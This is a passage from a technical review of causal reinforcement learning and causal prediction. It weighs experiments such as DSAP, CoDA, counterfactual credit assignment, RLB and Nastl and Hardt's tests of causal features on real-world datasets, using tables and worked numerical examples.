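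The experiment confirms that a standard agent will rely on a misleading cue, and shows how much it helps to know which inputs to ignore. It does not show that an agent can identify those inputs itself. A test of that would give both agents all 12 numbers and let one work out which are unreliable, perhaps by comparing the four training domains, since the hints took a different form in each.

The size of the drop is also a poor measure by itself, because an agent that always scored zero would show no drop. With the heavy pole, the causal agent scored 346 while the hints were valid, against 490 for the standard agent. The hints were useful during that period, so an agent that ignores them is more robust but scores lower in familiar conditions.

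### Robots that meet changed objects

Tests on simulated robots involve more realistic physics. *CausalWorld* (2020) introduced a benchmark in which a three-fingered robot arranges blocks into a goal shape. Researchers can intervene on properties of the environment, such as the mass, size and colour of the blocks, to test different kinds of generalisation separately. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the benchmark's 12 test protocols, which use two ranges of values for these properties. The benchmark can give an agent a ready-made list of measurements instead of camera images, and the agent in the 2022 paper uses that list. Tests that use the list can show whether an agent copes with heavier blocks, but not whether it could have identified weight as relevant.

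Some of the strongest recent results come from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*. Their agent learns a graph of how state variables and actions affect one another, then uses the graph to filter the description of the situation and as an input to the policy. After training, the researchers swapped the block the robot had to lift for a ball, increased the friction of a table it had to wipe, and changed the shapes and colours of blocks it had to stack. The stacking task also contained an immovable block as a distraction.

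| Agent | Lift a ball | Wipe a rougher table | Stack changed blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 24% | 22% | 26% |
| CDL | 78% | 63% | 60% |
| ICIN, true graph supplied | 90% | 78% | 62% |
| GRADER, learned graph | 89% | 82% | 87% |
| DSAP, learned graph | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| DSAP, deliberately false graph | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| DSAP, no filtering of the state | 70% | 72% | 58% |

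DSAP has the highest average in every column, but in stacking it leads GRADER by only three percentage points, while results varied by about ten points between training runs. Its lead in wiping is more convincing. The comparison with SAC is weak evidence about generalisation, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to rewards too rare for it to learn from.

The false graph lowered DSAP's success rate by 9 to 21 points, which is good evidence that the content of the graph matters. But even with the false graph, DSAP matched CDL in lifting and clearly beat it in the other two tasks. In stacking, it did much better than ICIN, which had the true graph. Much of the difference between these agents must therefore come from something other than the correctness of their graphs, such as how they explore, train their policies or process the state.

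Wang, Zhao and colleagues also compared the learned graphs with the true ones. In the robot environment, 93.7% of DSAP's decisions about whether to include an arrow were correct, against 89.9% for CDL and 82.3% for GRADER. A sparse graph can score high on accuracy despite missing arrows, as the empty graph in Madapathi's first version shows, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues also calculated precision and recall, on which an empty graph would do badly. GRADER had the least accurate graph but beat CDL in all three changed tasks, which is further evidence that graph accuracy does not determine success.

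The test with the false graph measures only how often the robot succeeds, though they present it as an evaluation of interpretability. The drop in success shows that the policy is sensitive to the graph, which is relevant to faithfulness, but it doesn't show that a person could use the graph to predict or explain what the robot does.

### Better graphs or more varied data

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) directly tests whether better causal graphs cause better predictions. The demonstrations come from several agents that coordinate, for example by making way for each other in a narrow corridor. These data contain many spurious correlations because the agents often respond to the same things.

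Ghosh breaks these correlations by making the demonstrators act partly at random:

P(action) = (1 − σ) × P(expert's action) + σ × P(random action)

When σ is 0 the data contain only expert behaviour, and when it is close to 1 the agents act almost at random. As σ rose, the graphs recovered from the data became more accurate, and predictions about agents with a hostile policy not seen in training improved by up to a factor of about 100.

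Across 1,240 trained models, those with better causal graphs made better predictions under changed policies, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation disappeared when Ghosh compared only models trained on demonstrations with the same randomness (σ). Randomness was a confounder because more random demonstrations improved both the graphs and the predictions. A model without a graph did as well as the causal model when trained on the same data.

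The graph did help when agents saw only part of their surroundings. In a stretched version of a two-door task, the causal model's error was about half that of the model without a graph. But a false graph increased the error in all six groups of environments, by a median factor of 1.16 to 17.9 depending on the group. A designer who is unsure of the graph may therefore do better without one.

Random actions did not prepare the models for rearranged spaces. Ghosh moved the models to new layouts and divided their error there by their error in the training layout. In the layouts that rearranged space, this ratio rose from 1.9 at the lowest σ to 5.3 at the highest, both with and without a graph. Ghosh attributes this to random actions exploring only the space where they take place. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because lower error in the training layout also raises the ratio.

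Ghosh's result is compatible with Madapathi's finding that a sparse graph did help models trained on the same data. Madapathi's agents considered combinations of settings absent from the training data, whereas random behaviour in Ghosh's tasks eventually covers most of what a new policy might do in a familiar layout. Ghosh's experiments measured only prediction errors, not how well an agent would act on the predictions.

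### Where the variables come from

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the variables. Wang (2026), CDL's first author, notes in the slides *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* that CDL and several later methods assume that the relevant factors are given. Baselines often receive the same variables, so the comparisons can be fair, but all the agents start with part of the problem solved.

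Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the harder case, in which an agent must learn both the variables and the graph from images. They argue that earlier environments were unsuitable because testers could not adjust the number of variables, the density of the graph or the length of its causal chains. They compared several learning methods and found that models with built-in structure and separate modules can be better at finding causal relations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues later adapted the chemistry task from this work for DSAP. Their method assumes a state that is already divided into variables, which they name as its main limitation.

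*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for learned variables than Madapathi. It adds a causal graph to the latent variables of several existing world models and reports better generalisation than the same kind of model without one. The two results need not conflict. The plug-in trains in stages, and its analysis of which variables a model can identify relies on an anchor that aligns them, while Madapathi's latent model had nothing to align its variables.

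A fixed causal graph may not work even when its variables are correct. When a robot pushes a red block into a blue one, force passes from the gripper to the red block and then to the blue one. If the robot lifts the red block instead, there is no connection between the blocks. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) propose a model that generates a new graph for each possible action and can handle any number of objects. They have not yet reported results, but they plan to compare the model with equally expressive ones that lack explicit mechanisms. This comparison is needed to separate the effect of causal structure from that of a larger or better network.

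Wang's slides describe FLAM, a method for finding variables in unlabelled videos. It divides each image into a fixed number of factors and infers a separate action for each. It predicted videos more accurately than a model with a single action for the whole scene, and the researchers could change one character's movements without affecting the others. But when two characters always moved alike in the training videos, the method could merge them into one factor, and the model could not then represent an intervention that moves only one of them.

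## Experiments that train agents on counterfactual outcomes

An agent sees only the results of the actions it took. It could learn more from each episode if it could work out what would have happened had it acted differently. Some researchers therefore let agents replay an episode with different actions. Others recombine parts of recorded events into new training data, or judge an action by comparing its result with what would have happened otherwise. Most of their experiments measure how quickly an agent learns, not how well it copes when conditions change.

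### Replaying an episode with different actions

A world model may follow the rules of an environment correctly and still be bad at inventing realistic situations to practise in. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, therefore took the situations from real episodes. Their algorithm, counterfactually guided policy search, repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode, and the program records its observations and actions.
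2. A network infers from the record the circumstances that the agent could not influence. These are the noise in the structural causal model.
3. The program replays the same circumstances in the model with different actions.
4. The training procedure makes the actions that scored well more likely.

The test was a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets and cannot pull them. At each step, every tile had a 90% chance of looking empty, whatever it contained. A wall had a 0.5% chance of staying hidden for all 50 steps of an episode, so a complete record of the episode revealed almost the whole level.

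The model predicted a policy's score more accurately when the network used more of the record. Without a record, the network generated levels from scratch, and many of them were unsolvable. Agents trained on levels inferred from complete episodes outperformed agents trained on levels generated from scratch or inferred from the first observation alone.

The experiment shows that practising on real levels works better than practising on poorly invented ones. It provides little evidence about learning causes, because Buesing and colleagues gave the model the true rules and trained the inference network on the true levels. They also prove that with a perfect model, real and invented levels give the same prediction on average. The method therefore helps only where rules are easier to model than situations.

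### Recombining independent parts

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduces CoDA, a method that works without predicting the future. It uses the fact that objects usually interact only occasionally. Billiard balls, for example, roll independently between collisions.

The program takes two recorded moments from a billiards game and checks whether the red and blue balls are moving independently in each. If they are, it combines the red ball's motion from one moment with the blue ball's motion from the other. It discards the combination if the balls would no longer be independent in the new arrangement. A thousand recorded moments with two independent parts allow a million combinations. These combinations contain no new information about collisions, and adding them makes collisions a smaller share of the training data.

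Agents learned to play a version of Pong offline. CoDA doubled the training data by recombining transitions, while MBPO, a strong conventional method, added the same amount of data from a learned world model.

| Recorded transitions | Success, real data only | With world-model data | With CoDA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13% | 19% | 44% |
| 50,000 | 23% | 37% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 66% | 78% |
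| 250,000 | 78% | 78% | 85% |

The CoDA agent trained on 50,000 transitions did slightly better than an ordinary agent trained on twice as many. Its lead shrank from 31 percentage points to 7 as the dataset grew, so its main benefit was needing less data.

The method depends on correctly recognising which objects are independent. In a task with bouncing objects, agents learned faster when this information came from the simulator than when it came from a learned check. In two robot tasks, Pitis and colleagues wrote the rule by hand, treating objects more than 10 cm apart as independent.

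They also describe how a check can go wrong. Suppose a robot works in two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor never changes within each room, so it seems not to affect how the robot moves. A program that swapped floors between the rooms would create records of a robot sliding on dry ground, and an agent would learn from events that could not have happened.

### Separating skill from luck

A common family of training methods, called policy gradients, makes an action more or less likely in proportion to

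credit = return − baseline

The return is the total reward that followed the action, and the baseline is an estimate of what the agent would have received anyway. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) improve the baseline by using information from after the action. In their example, Alice plays football badly, but her new teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and wins them the game.

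A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The teams seemed equal before the game, so an ordinary baseline is 0, and Alice's mistakes receive a credit of 1 when her team wins. If a team with Megan wins 95% of its games, a baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the credit falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The baseline may use later information only if the agent's action did not influence that information. A baseline that included the final score would always equal the return, so every action would receive zero credit and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to extract information from the episode that predicts the return, and a second to predict the action from that information. Training penalises the first network if the second predicts the action better than the agent's policy alone does.

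In one test, an agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1 point. Each apple was worth 1 or 10 points depending on the episode, so the total could vary by 90 points for reasons unrelated to the key. A standard agent needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method learned the task quickly and consistently. When apples were always worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

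In a simpler test, the method did worse when luck played almost no part, because the extracted information still contained traces of the action, so the agent attributed some of its own influence to chance.

The method averages over episodes with similar luck but different actions, without having to work out exactly what would have happened in a particular episode if the agent had acted differently. Despite its name, it therefore needs no structural causal model.

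### One coin, two models

As in the earlier drug trial, that exact question may have no answer that anyone can check. The fair coin in Nayebi's proof shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let U be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent chooses action 0 or action 1 without seeing the coin. In the constant model, the outcome is U whatever the agent does. In the flip model, the outcome is U after action 0 but 1 − U after action 1.

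Both models give outcome 1 half the time after either action, so no experiment that only sets the action can distinguish them, however often someone repeats it. If the agent took action 0 and the outcome was 1, the coin must have shown heads. Had the agent taken action 1 instead, the outcome would still have been 1 under the constant model, but 0 under the flip model. Whatever the agent did and whatever the outcome was, the models disagree about what the other action would have produced.

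An experimenter who saw the coin before choosing an action could settle the matter. But noise terms usually stand for things that nobody observes.

The disagreement matters if outcome 1 is a success and someone proposes to switch from action 0 to action 1. Both models predict the same average result, but the switch never does harm in the constant model, while in the flip model it turns a success into a failure in half of all cases. Yang and colleagues prove that recorded data determine the average effect of a switch, but not its effect in a single case or the probability of harm. They propose a robot planner that rejects a change of plan if the probability of harm is high. In this example, the planner's decision would depend entirely on which model it had.

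Experiments can sometimes narrow the range of values a counterfactual probability could have. If action 0 succeeds 20% of the time and action 1 succeeds 90% of the time, switching from action 0 to action 1 can do harm in at most 10% of cases, because action 1 fails only 10% of the time. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) studies which counterfactual probabilities one can compute exactly from the results of all possible experiments.

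### Choosing a model by assumption

When several models fit the experimental results, researchers add assumptions. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides these into restrictions on the causal structure and restrictions on the equations. Either kind can settle the coin example by ruling out the flip model. If the action is known not to affect the outcome, the arrow between them can be left out of the causal graph. Alternatively, the equations can be restricted by assuming that heads never gives a lower outcome than tails, whatever the action.

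The Gumbel-max model, the subject of *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), restricts the equations when there are a limited number of possible outcomes. It draws a random number g for each possible outcome k and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log P(k | action) + gₖ

A counterfactual keeps the same random numbers and changes only the probabilities. In the coin example, both outcomes have probability one half after either action, so the selected outcome never changes, and the assumption amounts to the constant model. If the flip model is true, every prediction about the other action is wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the records.

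Wrong inferences about noise can also distort training. Buesing and colleagues warn that a model may attribute a bad result to the agent's action when circumstances caused it, and then overestimate how well other actions would have done. A counterfactual explanation shown to a person can be wrong for the same reason.

### Editing episodes instead of inventing them

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactuals in a way that depends much less on the choice between such models. They train a counterfactual world model, which takes a real transition and predicts how it would have differed under another action. In a game with random obstacles, an ordinary world model has to predict which obstacle appears next, while the counterfactual model can copy the obstacle from the record and only has to change what the player does. They prove that a counterfactual model can need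 less data than an ordinary one when the environment is much harder to predict than the effects of actions.

If a simulator can repeat the same noise with different actions, the model learns from the resulting pairs of outcomes. If only ordinary records exist, Kim and colleagues train a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an image of the next state. They run this process backwards to recover noise that would have produced the recorded image, then run it forwards from that noise with a different action to produce the counterfactual.

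Their training algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), usually groups each real episode with three counterfactual versions of it. The baseline for each version is the average return of the others:

credit of version j = return of version j − average return of the other versions

Suppose jumping is worth 2 points more than ducking, and luck adds or subtracts up to 50 points. Luck alone can make two independent episodes differ by 100 points, but two versions of the same episode share the same luck, so they differ only by the 2 points. The main comparison method, RLOO, applies the same formula to independent episodes.

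Kim and colleagues prove that the average update is correct with exact counterfactuals from any structural causal model that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities. The choice of model changes only how much the updates vary. Yang and colleagues show that sharing the noise multiplies the variance of a comparison between two actions by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For the coin, ρ is 1 in the constant model, so the comparison has no random error, and −1 in the flip model, so the variance doubles. The average difference is zero in both models, which is correct for two equally good actions.

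An agent can learn a good policy from false counterfactuals, so its success is not evidence that its model could correctly explain a particular failure.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of structural causal model matters in RiverSwim, a task in which an agent swims against a current. They compared several models that had the same transition probabilities but made different predictions about what other actions would have done. All the models gave almost exactly the correct average update and led to similar final scores. But RLOO's final score was also nearly the same, so counterfactuals helped little in this task.

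In another task, built like the flip model, the noise determines which action is better. Without shared luck, RLB's updates had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO's, and RLB learned slightly more slowly. With enough shared luck, RLB regained the advantage.

### How much the counterfactuals helped

The clearest gains came in a task where the agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number, but noise shifts its choice before scoring. RLB and RLOO had equal variance when the noise was negligible, but RLB's was 45 times lower when the noise had a standard deviation of 60. After ten million interactions, RLB's average score was −25 and RLOO's was −57, where the best possible score is 0.

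At this noise level, a learned counterfactual model hardly distorted the updates. The systematic error was 1.8 times the size of the correct update with an ordinary world model and 8.7 times with counterfactual credit assignment.

In another task, up to 60 agents shared one reward, so for each agent the others' choices acted as luck. With 60 agents, exact counterfactuals required 181 interactions with the environment per update, so RLB did worse than counterfactual credit assignment for the same number of interactions. It did better when learned models replaced the extra interactions.

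The most realistic test used images from the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser. Kim and colleagues changed the game so that the player had to jump over some obstacles, duck under others and ignore the rest. They trained each agent 15 times.

| Training method | Collisions per obstacle | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient | 7.6% | 72 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 9.5% | 90 |
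| RLOO, simulator | 7.3% | 104 |
| RLB, simulator | 3.3% | 114 |
| RLOO, ordinary world model | 7.9% | 98 |
| RLB, counterfactual world model | 3.8% | 109 |

RLB's collision rate in the simulator was less than half of RLOO's, but the averages may exaggerate the difference. RLOO's rate had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across runs. One failed run with a 59% collision rate and fourteen runs at 3.6% would produce RLOO's average and standard deviation. If something like this happened, the counterfactuals mainly prevented occasional failures and helped little in a typical run.

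PPO, which uses no counterfactuals, also had a collision rate of 3.3%, with slightly more variation between runs than RLB in the simulator. A hundred updates took 75 minutes with the counterfactual world model, compared with 7 to 8 minutes for the methods that used the simulator directly.

The diffusion model did not perfectly separate luck from action. From the recovered noise, a classifier could identify the agent's original action 98% of the time. In principle, this could bias the updates, as it did in counterfactual credit assignment. But the finished counterfactual images did not further help the classifier identify the original action, and the measured bias was small.

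Kim and colleagues also used two tasks in which rewards arrive long after the decisions that earned them. In a version of the key-and-door task, RLB with a learned counterfactual model succeeded in 98.2% of episodes and PPO in 98.1%. In the other task, where the agent had to keep track of several unfinished choices at once, RLB with the learned model reached almost 100%, compared with 94% for RLOO with an ordinary world model and 82% for RLOO without one. The two model-based agents updated their policies about four times as often as the agent without a model, so only the comparison between those two isolates the benefit of counterfactuals.

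### Faster learning and changed conditions

None of these experiments tests whether the agents generalise to changed conditions. The Sokoban levels all came from the same generator, CoDA's agents faced the task they had trained on, and the dinosaur met new sequences of the same obstacles. Lower variance and extra data let an agent reach a given score sooner, but they do not prevent it from relying on a cue that later stops working, because a replay of a CoinRun level would still have the coin at the right-hand end.

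A program can break a correlation in recorded data by swapping one part of a scene and leaving the rest unchanged. *MoCoDA* (2022) extends CoDA, which makes such swaps, by replacing the swapped fragments with predictions from a learned model. This gives the designer more control over the situations the agent trains on, which can include situations absent from the recorded data. But the method requires advance knowledge of which variables influence which.

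Pitis and colleagues point out that a component trained only on real data may perform much worse on combinations absent from that data. In their Pong experiment, for example, they used a reward function learned from real transitions to score the recombined ones. A model may also need to be able to exploit the structure of counterfactual data to benefit from it. In Madapathi's simulations, training on counterfactual pairs helped some structured models but not the baselines.

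## Tests on recorded data from the real world

In simulations, researchers choose which correlations will stop holding. Records from hospitals, schools and censuses contain changes that nobody designed, so they are a harder test of whether causal relationships stay stable enough to be useful. Most of these tests evaluate predictors, which estimate an outcome but take no action.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

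The most direct test comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which uses 16 classification tasks from public datasets on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The tasks include predicting whether a person has diabetes, whether a hospital patient will die and whether a student will answer a question correctly. Each dataset covers several domains, which are groups or settings with different statistics, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt trained models on one or more domains and tested them on a domain the models had not seen.

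Nastl and Hardt sorted the input variables, or features, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set adds features whose influence is uncertain or may run both ways. For diabetes, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, meaning they are effects of diabetes. The causal set is often very small, with 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital deaths.

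They trained about 42,000 models, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and selected the best ones using data from the training domains only. Models with all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both training and new domains in all 16 tasks. Models with the arguably causal features also did better than those with only the causal ones in all 16. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

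In seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy in new domains than models using only causal features. The causal models lost less only when predicting hospital deaths. There, the causal model predicted the same outcome for every patient, which made it stable and very easy to interpret but useless.

The results were more surprising for anti-causal features, which five tasks had. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they failed badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

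Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. No subset significantly beat the full set of features, except in ASSISTments, a dataset from a tutoring program. Every subset that beat the full set there left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly influences whether a student answers correctly, so the models generalised better without a causal feature.

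### Why an effect can be the better clue

A small example shows how this can happen without contradicting causal theory. Suppose the answer is yes in half of all cases, and there are two cues that are independent given the answer. One is a cause of the answer and matches it 70% of the time. The other is an effect of the answer and matches it 90% of the time in training.

The cues disagree in 34% of cases. Only the effect is right in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all cases, and only the cause is right in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The best predictor therefore always gives the effect's answer and is right 90% of the time.

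If the effect matches the answer only 75% of the time in a new domain, the accuracy of the predictor that uses it drops 15 percentage points to 75%. This is still better than the 70% accuracy of a predictor that uses the cause, which stays the same. Using the cause is more accurate only if the effect matches the answer less than 70% of the time. If the relationship reverses and the effect matches only 10% of the time, using the cause is far better.

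Causal theory gives a guarantee for such extreme cases. If a predictor uses all the direct causes of the outcome, and the way they produce the outcome never changes, no other predictor has a lower worst-case error over all possible interventions on the features. But a new state or hospital is rarely the worst case. Nastl and Hardt dispute only whether the theory's assumptions are realistic for data like theirs.

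### Searching for relationships that hold everywhere

Experts may sort features badly, so some methods look for stable relationships by comparing several training domains. Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), tests every set of features. A set passes if the outcome depends on it in the same way in every domain. The method keeps only the features that all passing sets share. It assumes that a change of domain may alter the features but not the mechanism by which the direct causes produce the outcome, as Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*. The set of direct causes then always passes, so any feature common to all passing sets must be a direct cause.

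Godon and colleagues use this idea to learn short lists of yes-or-no rules. They warn that easy-to-read rules can still rely on spurious correlations, so a doctor who reads them may draw false conclusions about a disease.

The method often returns nothing. With the two cues, for example, suppose the effect matches the answer 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another, and nothing else differs. The cause passes the test, but so does the empty set, because half of all answers are yes in both domains. These two sets share no features, so the method returns nothing. To find the cause, it needs domains that differ in how often the cause indicates yes. If the cause indicates yes in 80% of cases in one domain instead of 50%, the share of yes answers there rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, and the empty set fails the test.

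In Nastl and Hardt's data, invariant causal prediction found causes in one of six tasks. PC, an older causal discovery algorithm, found causes in four of 14 tasks. It identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but the causation probably runs the other way. The features these algorithms chose never predicted better than the arguably causal set.

Finding only some of the causes can be worse than finding none. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes and two effects of an outcome Y:

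Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new domain, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift up by t, while X₄ depends on Y as before. If the training domains differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns only X₁. The table gives the average squared error of four predictors in the new domain.

| Features used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
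| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable effect X₄ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Using all the features is better than using only the two causes until t reaches about 2.4, which is a large shift compared with the noise. The predictor that uses only X₁ is the worst at every t because it cannot respond when X₂ changes. The stable effect improves prediction at every t, so discarding all effects would make predictions worse even under large shifts.

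Kostin and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to list candidate predictors, then choosing among them with a few labelled cases from the new domain. In this example, four labelled cases were too few to rule out bad candidates at medium shifts, while eight gave much better results. They prove that the number of cases needed grows as the candidates become more similar in accuracy, and that below this number no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list.

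Effects also belong in the ideal predictor when conditions do not change. The smallest set of features that contains all the available information about an outcome consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested such sets on 3,450 synthetic tasks. Knowing the true set reduced a typical neural network's error by 24%, but XGBoost, a tree ensemble that selects features as it learns, gained only 4%. Sets estimated by causal discovery algorithms rarely did better than using all the features. The algorithms often missed relevant features, which reduces accuracy more than including useless ones does, and they became too slow on the large tables where a correct set would have helped most.

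### Penalising relationships that change

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful features, which images do not have. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a network learn its own. One part of the network, φ, turns the input into a representation, and a second part, f, turns the representation into a prediction. Training solves

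minimise Σ Rᵉ(f ∘ φ), where f must be the best possible predictor from φ in every training domain e

Here Rᵉ is the average error in domain e. Ordinary training minimises the error on the pooled data without the condition on f.

In the earlier example, the cause matches the answer 70% of the time, while the effect matches it 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. When both cues indicate yes, the probability of yes is 95% in the first domain and 90% in the second. No single rule that uses the effect gives the right probability in both domains, so IRM should discard the effect and keep the cause. If the effect were 90% reliable in both training domains, nothing in training would lead IRM to discard it, even if it later became unreliable.

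A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), adds a penalty for unequal errors:

minimise Σ Rᵉ + β × variance of the Rᵉ

Predicting from the effect gives error rates of 10% and 20% in the two domains, while predicting from the cause gives 30% in both. The variance of the effect's error rates is only 0.0025, so REx selects the cause only if β is above 120. The designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability without knowing how large the next shift will be.

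Eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks had enough training domains to use IRM, REx and three related methods. None of these methods did better on any of the eight tasks than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

They have also done poorly on image benchmarks. A typical one, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a model trained on three of these styles must recognise objects in the fourth. In a large comparison in 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no specialised method systematically beat ordinary training. In 2026, Kostin and colleagues still described this as a frequent result on realistic benchmarks.

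*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to too few training domains. The guarantee for invariant prediction holds only if the domains together cover all combinations of causal and spurious factors. With only a few domains, penalising relationships that change between them may also remove information about the causes. Ensembles, which average several trained networks or several stages of one network's training, beat ordinary training by a large margin without searching for causes. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles work by preserving more of the useful information.

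Some newer papers report better results for causal methods. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that its method had the highest average accuracy of those compared on several image benchmarks, including PACS. This is evidence that a causally motivated method can outperform others, but comparing complete methods does not show how much of the gain comes from the causal part.

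In *CAFE* (2026), reinforcement learning agents use an approximate causal graph to construct new features for a predictor. When the researchers changed the inputs but kept the causal mechanisms fixed, performance fell a quarter to a third as much as with the strongest correlation-based methods. That test matches the assumptions of causal theory, so the test on census data is more informative. There, the researchers moved models from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. CAFE kept 91.4 to 95.2% of its original performance, and in two of the three cases a leading correlation-based method did worse than using the unprocessed features.

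These percentages measure stability rather than final accuracy. In the example with two cues, a predictor that follows the cause always keeps 100% of its performance. A predictor that follows the effect keeps only 89% if the effect's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, but it is still more accurate than the first. Even so, the census results show that building features from correlations can do harm in realistic conditions.

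### When the causes are the unstable part

The 70% in the example never changed, but relationships between causes and outcomes can change too. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If such differences are common, being a cause does not ensure that a feature has the same effect everywhere.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, compared features' relationships with the outcome across domains in three of the datasets with the largest performance gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal or arguably causal had the least stable relationships with the outcome. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty in remembering or seeing in the task on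 public health insurance. Many non-causal features had almost the same relationship with the outcome in every domain. The all-feature models therefore had more stable information to use, so it is unsurprising that they outperformed the causal models.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some features were wrongly labelled as causal or were affected by unmeasured confounders. They criticise the original study for not checking stability before choosing features. Their criticism explains the result but does not show that using only causes is good practical advice, because a designer with no data from the new domain cannot check which relationships will hold there. The two sides largely agree that the assumptions of causal theory did not hold in these data.

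The reply also includes a simulation with a stable feature x and a group of other features r:

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

In training, s is 1. The model with all features did better when s was also 1 in the test, but the model with only x did better when s was −1. That change reverses the relationship between r and y, which is drastic. If x and r are unrelated and average zero, the extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the model with all features and to s² for the model with only x, so the model with all features does better as long as s in the test is above 0.5. Although r is labelled non-causal in the simulation, an equation that computes y from r would normally make r a cause. The simulation therefore compares stable with unstable features, which need not be the same as comparing causes with non-causes.

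In *When Shift Happens* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If another state has different policies, the relationship between income and food stamps changes, even if income is a real cause of who receives them. Similarly, in the hockey example, the success rate of ordered shots fell when more players had hidden injuries.

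Non-causal features can then help by acting as proxies for the confounder. For example, a bandage may be a sign of an injury that causes a missed shot, even though the bandage itself does not cause the miss. In simulations with a known causal graph, adding more such proxies reduced the prediction error. The researchers also compared methods on real data from the benchmark that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table gives average accuracy in new domains.

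| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which trains for the worst domain | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal features did worst with every method, but the arguably causal features slightly outperformed the full set with three of the five methods. The advantage of using all the features therefore depends partly on the learning method. These averages come from five random choices of training settings, which may understate how well IRM and REx perform if they need careful tuning.

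The experiments are more convincing than the evidence that hidden confounding is the cause. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the relationship between features and outcome changes across domains, and most of their estimates are close to 2. A yes-or-no outcome can contain at most 1 bit of information, so these estimates cannot be accurate. The relationship can also change for reasons other than hidden confounding, such as different eligibility rules.

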